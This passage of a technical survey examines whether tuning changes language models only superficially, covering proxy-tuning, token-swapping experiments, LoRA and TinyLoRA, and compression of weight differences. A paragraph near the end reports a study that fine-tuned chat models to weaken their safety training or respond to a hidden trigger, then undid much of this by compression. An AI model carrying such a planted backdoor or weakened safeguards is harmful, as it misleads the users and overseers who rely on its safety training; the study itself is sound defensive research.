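Proxy-tuning adjusts every prediction instead of replacing selected words. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, take a large base model M, a small base model M⁻ and the tuned version of the small one, M⁺. Each model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token x. The method adds the small pair's difference to the large model's logit:

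s(x) = s_M(x) + s_M⁺(x) − s_M⁻(x).

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Exponentiation turns sums into products, so the new probability is proportional to

p_M(x) · p_M⁺(x) / p_M⁻(x).

Suppose the large base model gives "Question", "Answer" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and tuning changed the small model's probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The ratios of the small model's tuned to untuned probabilities are 0.4, 0.25 and 7. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and normalizing raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1 to about 0.69. Where tuning didn't change the small model's probabilities, all the ratios are 1 and the large model's prediction stays the same.

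Liu and colleagues applied the difference between Llama-2-7b and its chat model to Llama-2-70b. The large model's win rate on open-ended requests rose from 3.7 to 88.0 per cent, close to the 90.4 per cent of its own chat version. Over five measures, the method closed 88 per cent of the gap between base and chat model on average, but the results varied widely. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, about half of the way to the chat model's 51.8 per cent. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model gave true answers in 92.3 per cent of cases, compared with 85.8 per cent for the chat model.

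The adjustment mostly raised the probability of tokens such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While". In worked calculations with Llama-2-13b, it affected the choice of what to calculate more than the result. It changed the probability of tokens to the left of an equals sign by 0.131 on average, and of tokens to the right by 0.056.

This does not show that tuning teaches only style, because the same formula also transfers training that adds content. Liu and colleagues replaced the small chat model with a 7b model that had been trained extensively on program code. This nearly doubled Llama-2-13b's score on a programming test, from 33.7 to 65.7, but the small code model scored 68.9 on its own, so adding the larger base model did not help. With instruction tuning, the combination beat the small chat model on every measure but one, where the two were nearly equal. That contrast is better evidence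 for the superficial alignment hypothesis than the size of the gains, because it suggests that the answers also drew on what the large model had learned in pretraining.

The original method needs models with the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by combining the models' predictions byte by byte. Applying the difference between the predictions of OLMo 2 1B and its tuned version to Llama-3.1-8B consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the tuned OLMo model.

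### Three hand-written rules

Nudging and proxy-tuning still rely on a tuned model to say what should change. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, did without one. They multiplied the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B by factors from three rules and normalized the result:

1. The longer the answer, the more probable the token that ends it.
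2. Fifteen words become more or less probable by a fixed amount at every position. The rule suppresses "I" and "We", for instance, because the base model used them to refuse requests by mistake.
3. Every token that has already occurred in the answer becomes less probable.

The base model was compared with a copy of itself fine-tuned on the roughly 1,000 LIMA examples. A model of equal quality would win half of the comparisons. The base model won 2.4 per cent on its own and 24.4 per cent with the three rules. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4 per cent, removing only the second lowered it to 16.3, and removing only the third lowered it to 14.3.

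The answers were coherent but often not good, and the researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of requests. But no rule refers to the user's request, so if the model answers a question about kickball by explaining kickball, the connection between request and answer must come from the base model.

Other experiments support this. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA answers without the requests, and this model won 43.3 per cent of comparisons with the normally tuned one. In the prompting experiments of Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a first-answer score of 6.83 with URIAL's answers alone and 6.95 with the full prompt. The base model can evidently match answers to requests. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request in 80.4 per cent of cases before tuning and 77.4 per cent after.

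The answers used for training don't have to be good examples. After fine-tuning only on mathematics problems and their solutions, Llama-2-7B won 23.7 per cent of comparisons on general requests, and mostly wrote ordinary prose when a request had nothing to do with mathematics. However, a model fine-tuned on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves.

### How a few tokens can decide an answer

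If 6 per cent of the positions in a 300-token answer are shifted, a typical share for the chat models of 2023, the answer has 18 shifted positions. At a shifted position, the base model ranks at least three other tokens above the chat model's choice, so it gives that choice a probability of at most 0.25. Even if the base model always reproduced the other 282 tokens, its chance of sampling the chat model's full answer would be at most 1 in 4¹⁸, or about 1 in 69 billion.

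Differently worded answers may be equally good, so correctness is the fairer test. Suppose a solution has 18 decisive positions, each with a 5 per cent risk of a choice that leads to an error the model never corrects. If the risks are independent, 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 per cent, of solutions are correct. Halving the risk at each position raises this to 63 per cent. The two models could be identical everywhere else and still differ this much, because each choice becomes part of the text on which all later predictions depend.

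In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team tested whether this happens in practice by swapping tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and its two RLVR versions. One model writes the answer, and at every position the team computes the JS divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the next token comes from the other model. After a set number of swaps, the first model finishes alone. The team averages accuracy over 32 answers to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem.

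The table shows how many swaps it took to bring a base model up to about the level of the RL model, or an RL model down to about the level of the base model. It includes only swaps that changed the token.

| Problems and RL version | Writer | Tokens swapped in | Share of answer | Swaps per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SimpleRL | Base | RL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
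| 2024, SimpleRL | RL | Base | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| 2024, DAPO | Base | RL | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| 2024, DAPO | RL | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | Base | RL | 1.5% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | RL | Base | 4.7% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | Base | RL | 6.5% | 230 | 5% | over 33% |
| 2025, DAPO | RL | Base | 9.9% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

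Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and the first few already made a measurable difference. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore does not depend on a single token. Most of the base-model tokens that ruined a solution looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

The insertions into the base model's answers are the more convincing half of the experiment because they raised accuracy from 8 to 44 per cent. Accuracy can fall for many reasons, such as another model's tokens disrupting a long calculation, but such a disruption is very unlikely to raise it that much.

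Although DAPO contributed only a small share of the tokens, that share averaged 280 tokens per answer, almost as long as the entire 300-token answer in the example above. The RL model also had to run at every position, because the method uses its predictions to decide where to swap tokens and what to insert.

### What this says about where a capability came from

If a base model shows a behaviour after a small addition, any part of the behaviour that the addition did not contain must come from the base model. How much this proves depends on how much the addition contains, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure adaptations by the length of a program. URIAL and the three rules are fixed before any request arrives, so they can't hold the facts for a thousand different answers. With URIAL, for example, Mistral-7b correctly gave Facebook's new company name as Meta, while Mistral-Instruct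 denied that the name had changed. There is a strong case that factual knowledge and the basic ability to match an answer to a request both come from the base model.

The evidence is weaker for reasoning, because in Nudging, proxy-tuning and the swapping experiments a tuned model helps write every answer. Hewitt and colleagues compare the problem to chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but identifying the other 5 per cent of cases and finding the right moves there could be very complicated. Similarly, the swapping experiments show that the base model can carry out most of a solution once the RL model has made certain choices, but not that the base model could have made those choices reliably.

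The Qwen team describes the better solutions as already accessible to the base model, and most of the RL model's preferred tokens were among the base model's top three. But the base model put the right choices together in only about 8 per cent of its attempts at the 2024 problems. If a capability is anything a model can do occasionally, reinforcement learning added none, but if it requires dependable success, most of it came from the training.

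A substitute for tuning can succeed without showing that tuning works in the same way. Proxy-tuning made Llama-2-70b more truthful than the chat model but much worse at mathematics, and the same examples led to different follow-up answers depending on whether they were in the prompt or in the training data. We can therefore infer little about how far tuning moved the weights from a short prompt that makes a base model imitate a chat model. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a better prompt may succeed where URIAL did not.

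A capability that clearly comes from the base model may still have been learned from instruction data rather than ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Meta had included instruction data in Llama-2's pretraining. They got similar results when they repeated their fine-tuning experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately added any, but they report the three rules only for Llama-2-7B. The midtraining of newer base models such as Olmo 3 deliberately includes instruction data, so a prompt that works on them may be drawing on what they learned from worked examples of requests and answers.

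## Training with few adjustable parameters

Prompts and token swaps leave the base model's weights unchanged. Other experiments change the weights but limit the change in advance, sometimes to a few hundred adjustable numbers, or parameters. If such training works about as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, then a small change was enough for the task. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis treat this as evidence for it, but it doesn't show what change full fine-tuning makes.

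### Training in a random subspace

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning needs. For a model with D weights that start at θ₀, they trained only a short vector v of d numbers and computed the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where P is a random matrix that stays fixed during training. Each number in v moves all the weights at once, in a direction that chance picked in advance. The researchers repeated the training with different values of d. The smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that model. If full fine-tuning reaches an accuracy of 85 per cent, for example, the target is 76.5 per cent.

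RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model for classifying text, has 355 million weights. It needed 207 numbers to learn whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and 774 to learn whether two questions mean the same. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks along the way. The dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. They concluded that pretraining gives a model a framework for describing a new task with a few numbers.

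The 90 per cent target is lenient because it applies to the score, not the improvement. On a yes-or-no task where guessing gets 50 per cent right, 90 per cent of a score of 85 is 76.5, which is only about three quarters of the way from 50 to 85. Choosing between two labels is also a far narrower task than answering any request a user might make.

A small example shows why random directions can work. Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at zero, and solves its task whenever they add up to 6. Ordinary training might move them to (2, 2, 2). Training restricted to the random direction (2, 1, −1) would reach (6, 3, −3), which also adds up to 6. One adjustable number is enough because the solutions form a plane, and almost every line crosses it. The second solution is quite different from the first and more than twice as far from the start. A low intrinsic dimension therefore shows that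 there are many good solutions around the pretrained model, but not which one ordinary training finds. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved that ordinary training stays in such a small space, although they thought experiments suggested that it does.

### Low-rank adaptation

The most widely used restriction is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

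W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the chosen rank is 8, then B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together, B and A contain 2 · 4,096 · 8 = 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The trained pair of matrices is called an adapter.

The product BA has rank at most 8, but it generally changes all 16.8 million entries. The rank-1 change in the earlier example, with rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), is the column (0.1, 0.2) multiplied by the row (1, 2).

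Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. An adapter with 4.7 million trainable weights, less than 0.003 per cent of that total, scored 73.4 per cent at turning questions into database queries, and full fine-tuning scored 73.8. The adapter scored 91.7 per cent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and full fine-tuning scored 89.5. With adapters on two kinds of attention matrix, increasing the rank from 1 to 64 raised the score only from 73.4 to 73.5 on the first task and from 91.3 to 91.4 on the second.

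From this, Hu and colleagues inferred that the change needed to adapt a model has a low "intrinsic rank". As further evidence, they compared a rank-8 adapter with a rank-64 adapter and found that only the strongest direction overlapped clearly, so they regarded most of the others as noise. But both adapters came from LoRA training, so the comparison is weak evidence about full fine-tuning. They also did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They wrote that if the new task were in a language absent from the pretraining data, retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

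### Harder tasks and more data

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on harder tasks, programming and mathematics, using either plain text, as in pretraining, or requests with answers. The table gives the best scores in per cent. HumanEval is a test of writing short programs.

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
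|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming requests with answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics problems with solutions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4 | 64.2 |

On plain text, even rank 256 fell short of training all the weights, and the gap grew with the amount of data. On requests paired with answers, rank 256 was enough, but lower ranks sometimes were not. After four passes through the programming data, rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7. In mathematics, rank 64 already reached 62.4, perhaps because word problems in English are closer to what the model had read in pretraining.

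Biderman and colleagues also trained the model on a general mixture of about 326,000 examples and scored its conversation on MT-Bench. Training at rank 16 did as well as full fine-tuning within the margin of error, which is wide because the test has only 80 questions. This would be expected if learning to chat is mostly a matter of style. But on programming requests with answers, which are also instruction data, the same rank scored about 14 points below full fine-tuning.

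A year later, *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, set out the conditions under which LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate, the size of each training step, in every case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning. In SFT on instruction and reasoning data, high ranks reduced the prediction error as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept pace at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest.

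The company's two conditions are that the adapter has enough capacity for the data and that it covers all layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers with about the same number of parameters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help.

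These results largely agree with those of Biderman and colleagues. An adapter of rank 256 on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 0.7 billion parameters, so it is unsurprising that an adapter of similar size could not absorb 20 billion tokens of code. The results differ more at low ranks, but Thinking Machines measured prediction error in its SFT experiments, while Biderman and colleagues ran the programs that the model wrote. A small difference in prediction error could well become a larger difference in how many programs work, because a single wrong token can make a program fail.

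Reinforcement learning needed much less capacity. When Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers, a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit of information per answer, however long the answer is. Its run on about 10,000 problems, with 32 answers each, therefore provided at most about 320,000 bits, while the adapter has about 3 million parameters.

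### Enough for the task is not the same as what training does

None of these experiments shows that ordinary tuning makes a low-rank change. LoRA can only make low-rank changes, so its success shows only that such a change is good enough. When Biderman and colleagues examined the weight difference after full fine-tuning on code, they needed 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to account for 90 per cent of it. They point out that low-rank solutions may still exist, but that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them. They measured this only for training on plain text, so the result doesn't settle whether instruction tuning makes a low-rank change.

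Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the weights differently even when they do equally well on the task. The researchers compared the ten strongest directions of each tuned matrix with all the directions of the original matrix. Nearly every strong direction closely resembled an original one after full fine-tuning, but LoRA produced some that resembled none of them, which the researchers call "intruder dimensions". These appeared in RoBERTa models trained to classify text and in Llama-2-7B models trained on code or mathematics. In the Llama models, adapters up to at least rank 256 produced them, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics did not.

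An intruder dimension is a new mixture of a matrix's old directions. If it mixes all 4,096 of them equally, its cosine similarity with each is only 1/64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

To find out what these directions do, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder direction in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1 per cent, while the damage from tuning to the model's general language ability shrank by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength increased the damage. The intruders therefore caused a good part of the damage and contributed little to the task.

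LoRA usually preserves old abilities better than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming requests, after which it averaged 50.9 per cent on three tests of common sense and science with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4 per cent with full fine-tuning. But Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA with a high learning rate could damage old abilities more than full fine-tuning, and that when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, performance on the earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss after plain LoRA, which a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced by roughly 4 percentage points. Two models with the same score on the task they were trained for can therefore differ considerably on other tasks.

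### Reasoning with thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights still has about 3 million adjustable parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that needs far fewer. It keeps the two strongest directions of each weight matrix fixed and trains only how to recombine them. A small vector v controls the recombination through fixed random matrices. Many weight matrices share the same entries of v, so the total can be as low as one parameter.

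Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. They report that accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 adjustable parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95 per cent with 120. SFT reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. They suggest that in SFT the model has to store many details of the written answers that don't matter for the task, while the reward in GRPO identifies what matters.

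The starting score of 76 per cent is doubtful. In the paper's results for harder mathematics, the same model starts at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a figure taken from another study, and a model with 3 billion weights starts at 76.0. If 88.2 is right, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters added about 3 points instead of 15, and SFT with so few parameters made the model worse. Reinforcement learning does better than SFT whichever figure is right.

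The harder tests are more informative because the models had more room to improve on them. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after GRPO, for the Instruct model and for a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. The first and last rows come from the other study, so small gaps may reflect differences in procedure.

| Adjustable numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
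| 0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training just 13 parameters gave the Instruct model about two thirds of the improvement it got from training all the weights, and training 196 gave it 87 per cent. The mathematics model, which had not gone through the Instruct model's tuning, got only 29 per cent of the improvement from full training with 196 parameters, and was still 4.5 points behind with 100,352. Some of the Instruct model's apparent learning to reason with 13 parameters may therefore depend on its earlier tuning. *Tina* (2025), which combined LoRA with reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights, also started from a model already trained in reasoning.

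Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. Thinking Machines chose a Llama base model for its tests on GSM8K and a harder mathematics dataset because Qwen's developers are known to have used pretraining data that improves mathematical performance.

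### What a tiny update can select

Twenty-six bytes can hold only about 26 letters of text, so the update can't contain the methods for solving school mathematics. Those methods must already be in the fixed weights, and training selects or strengthens them. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change. They suggest that a few numbers may be enough to make it write longer solutions, which is known to improve results in mathematics. They found that solutions tended to get longer with larger updates, but did not test whether length alone explains the gain.

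Hu and colleagues measured how a rank-4 adapter changed one of GPT-3's attention matrices, which shows what selection can look like inside a matrix. In the four directions in which the adapter acted, the original matrix had a norm of only 0.32, compared with 21.67 in its own four strongest directions and 0.02 in random ones. The adapter's norm was 6.91, so training had greatly strengthened directions that the original matrix used weakly, though more than it used random ones. TinyLoRA can't do this, because it works only with the two strongest directions of each matrix. Both methods succeed, which suggests that very different small changes can bring out what a model already contains.

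An update with few parameters can still take a lot of training to find. In the GSM8K experiment, each training run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem on each pass, so it used 90,000 graded answers to set the 13 parameters.

Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their main experiments start from models that can already follow instructions, so their results don't show that training 13 parameters could turn a base model into an assistant. The closest evidence for conversation comes from Biderman and colleagues, whose rank-16 adapter has about 40 million adjustable parameters.

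## Size, rank and sparsity of the finished weight difference

Training with few adjustable parameters shows how small a change can be enough for a task. To see what change full fine-tuning makes, researchers subtract one released checkpoint's weights from another's. They can then measure the size of the weight difference Δθ, test how much of it they can remove without hurting the tuned model's performance, and count how many of its entries are zero.

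### Relative norm

The simplest measure of size is the relative norm, ‖Δθ‖ / ‖θ₀‖, which is the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the starting weights θ₀. In the earlier two-by-two example it was 0.1.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, report the average absolute change per weight. It was mostly below 0.0008 in the models on which researchers had tested earlier methods of compressing the weight difference, and between 0.002 and 0.004 in heavily tuned models such as Qwen3 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. If a base model's weights averaged 0.01 in absolute value, these changes would be less than 8 per cent of that average for the first group and 20 to 40 per cent for the second. The 0.01 is only an illustration, because the average differs between models and between layers. The gap between the two groups is a reason not to assume that tuning changes newer models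 as little as it changed those of 2023.

The amount of training data explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four amounts of the same mathematical data:

| Training examples | Average absolute change | Average singular value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 |

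With 140 times as much data, the average weight moved 4.4 times as far, while the average singular value of the weight difference grew sevenfold. This suggests that the change also spread over more directions, because growth in size alone would have raised both figures by the same factor.

The weight difference also depends on the kind of training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by SFT and one by RLVR, and that did about equally well at mathematics. SFT had changed the singular values of the weight matrices and rotated their strongest directions much more than RLVR had. The total shift in a matrix's singular values can't exceed the norm of the difference, so a large shift means the difference is large. But the difference can also be large when the singular values barely shift, because a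 matrix can rotate without changing them, so the paper also measures rotation.

A norm also doesn't measure how the weights affect behaviour, so a large norm doesn't guarantee that behaviour has changed. For example, swapping two units in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but the weight difference is far from zero. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make such a swap.

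### Deleting most of the difference at random

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"), which tests how much of the weight difference Δθ a tuned model needs. DARE sets each entry of Δθ to zero with probability p, multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p), and adds the result to the base model's weights. With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, and each becomes ten times as large.

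The rescaling works because a model computes its activations by adding up many products of weights and inputs. Suppose 1,000 entries of Δθ each contribute 0.001 to a sum of 1. Deleting 90% of them (p = 0.9) leaves about 100, which contribute 0.01 each after rescaling. The total is again about 1, with a typical error of 0.09. With p = 0.99, only about 10 remain, and the typical error is 0.31. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) derives that the variance of the error is proportional to p/(1−p), which is 9 at p = 0.9, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. The variance also grows with the square of the entries, so a model that has moved further from its base should tolerate less deletion.

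In the DARE experiments, deleting 90 per cent of the difference left the vectors at every layer very close to those of the original tuned model, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Without rescaling the remaining values, the models usually scored lower on school mathematics and a grammar test, and the gap widened as more of the difference was deleted.

*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* reports results for higher values of p. It evaluates the mathematics model on GSM8K, the programming model on HumanEval, and the chat model on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model has 7 billion weights.

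| Model | Nothing deleted | 95% deleted | 98.75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 41.6 | 36.6 | 20.4 |
| WizardCoder | 49.4 | 46.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2 chat | 45.2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The chat model lost the most when 95 per cent of the entries were dropped. Its score fell to 33.5, while *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports 39.0 for the untuned base model, so adding the surviving entries, each multiplied by 20, evidently made the model worse than adding none. Keeping the largest 5 per cent of the entries instead of a random 5 per cent raised the chat model's score to 40.0 but lowered the mathematics model's to 23.7.

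DARE shows that the entries of Δθ are redundant, in that many of them can substitute for one another. A random tenth of them is often enough, but the other nine tenths aren't useless, since a different random tenth would work about as well. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters can predict an election even though the other votes count too.

### Keeping only the signs

BitDelta keeps all the entries but reduces each one to its sign. For every weight matrix, the researchers replace the difference Δ by

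Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ),

where α starts as the average absolute value of the entries. If Δ has rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2), then α is 0.2 and Δ̂ has rows (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). The error has a squared norm of 0.02, against 0.18 for Δ itself, so the approximation loses 11 per cent. In a large matrix with normally distributed entries it loses 1 − 2/π, or about 36 per cent.

The researchers then keep the signs fixed and use 800 short passages of ordinary web text to adjust the scales, one per matrix, until the compressed model's logits match the original tuned model's as closely as possible. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

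| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7b, base | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
| 7b, chat | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| 7b, signs with average scale | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| 7b, signs with adjusted scale | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| 70b, base | 44.8 | 52.7 | – |
| 70b, chat | 52.8 | 47.6 | 7.12 |
| 70b, signs with average scale | 41.6 | 42.4 | 6.85 |
| 70b, signs with adjusted scale | 51.4 | 48.8 | 7.06 |

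With adjusted scales, the 7b model kept 94 per cent of tuning's gain on TruthfulQA and 73 per cent of its gain on GSM8K. The 13b model kept 93 and 88 per cent. With average scales, the 70b model did worse than the untuned base model on both tests, but adjusting a few hundred scales raised it to roughly the chat model's level. The relative strength of the change in different matrices evidently matters more than the exact size of each entry.

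BitDelta also tested a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest directions of the difference. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 128 directions take up as much storage as the signs. After a similar adjustment, the version with 128 directions scored 5.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.47 for the signs, and a version with 16 directions scored 4.99. On GSM8K, the version with 128 directions scored 11.8, lower than the base model. According to the paper's text, this test used Vicuna-7B, but the table lists the scores under Llama-2-7b chat. A separate plot shows that the change from Llama-2-7b to Vicuna was spread over many directions.

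A matrix of random entries shows why signs can do much better at equal storage. Its strongest 128 directions out of 4,096 hold only about 11 per cent of the squared norm, while the signs of its entries and a single scale preserve about 64 per cent. Real weight differences have more structure, but apparently not enough to make 128 directions the better choice.

This result is compatible with the success of LoRA, which trains a low-rank change from the start instead of trimming a finished one. Li and colleagues compared the two on the same mathematical data. An adapter of rank 512 scored 49.8 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a trimmed full fine-tune of about the same size scored 33.8. The full fine-tune scored 61.2 before trimming.

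### Do heavily tuned models compress less well?

Deleting and rounding together can shrink the difference further. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* presents UltraDelta, a method that rounds the entries to 16 levels and then deletes 95 per cent of them at random, level by level, so that the proportions between the levels stay the same. It deletes fewer entries in layers where the entries vary more, and it rescales the remaining entries by somewhat less than DARE would, to limit the error. Storing only one entry in 20, at 4 bits instead of 16, makes the difference 80 times smaller, ignoring the space needed to record which entries remain.

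The three 7b models averaged 45.6 after this compression, against 45.4 for the originals. The 13b models averaged 52.1 against 50.9, although the researchers had deleted 97 per cent of the entries. They suggest that compression may help by acting as regularization, but gains this small could easily be due to chance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 7b programming model's gain of 2.4 points amounts to solving about four more. The chat models took only a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could still hold a conversation.

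These models are from the Llama-2 generation, whose weight differences are comparatively small. Li and colleagues repeated such tests on heavily tuned models. Their method, D-QRELO, stores the signs of the weight difference and a scale, subtracts this approximation from the true difference, and keeps the strongest directions of the remainder. The signs alone take up a sixteenth of the original size, and everything D-QRELO stores takes up an eighth.

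| Tuned model and test | Base | Tuned | Signs only | D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, instruction following | 34.6 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned on mathematics, GSM8K | 5.5 | 88.9 | 39.2 | 84.8 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 7.8 | 45.6 | 8.1 | 42.3 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-14B, MATH | 64.2 | 92.3 | 21.0 | 91.4 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.8 | 23.8 |

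The signs worked much less well here than for Llama-2, and with them the 14B model scored far below its base model. Li and colleagues label these scores BitDelta, but for five of the models the scores are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for signs with average scales. The comparison therefore seems to leave out the adjustment that made the signs work for Llama-2-70b, so it probably overstates the failure. But the general finding doesn't depend on BitDelta. Across the first five models in the study, a low-rank approximation lost 36 per cent of the improvement from tuning. Delta-CoMe, which had been nearly lossless in its developers' tests, lost 14 per cent, and D-QRELO lost 6 per cent.

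The size of the difference helps to explain this. Keeping only the signs loses the same share of a large difference as of a small one, so a difference four times as large produces an error four times as large, which the compressed model adds to the base model's weights. More complex changes could also increase the error.

Compression lowered scores more on harder tasks. With D-QRELO, the distilled Llama model kept 79.1 of its 89.6 points on MATH but little more than half of its score on AIME. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions, with more steps where a small error can spoil the calculation. Models built on Qwen lost less than those built on Llama. In most of the models, compressing the first quarter of the layers did more damage than compressing later ones.

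### Behaviour that benchmarks miss

BitDelta warns that a compressed model can score well simply because its base model does, and therefore emphasizes tests on which base models struggle. For example, with average scales, the compressed version of Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral, scored 66.1 on a group of general tests, slightly more than the original's 65.2. But when asked for a casual advertising slogan of fewer than ten words, it wrote a long, formal one. After the scales were adjusted, it wrote a livelier slogan that only slightly exceeded the limit.

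Compression can also remove much of a specific behaviour with a smaller effect on general performance. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on data that weakened their safety training or taught them a special response to a hidden trigger. They then reduced the resulting weight difference to signs and scales. In Llama-2-7b-chat this undid up to 66 per cent of the damage to safety and up to 91 per cent of the triggered responses, while general performance fell by less than 10 per cent. The researchers consider this a security benefit, but compression could also largely remove a wanted behaviour without much effect on the usual scores.

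### Weights that stay the same

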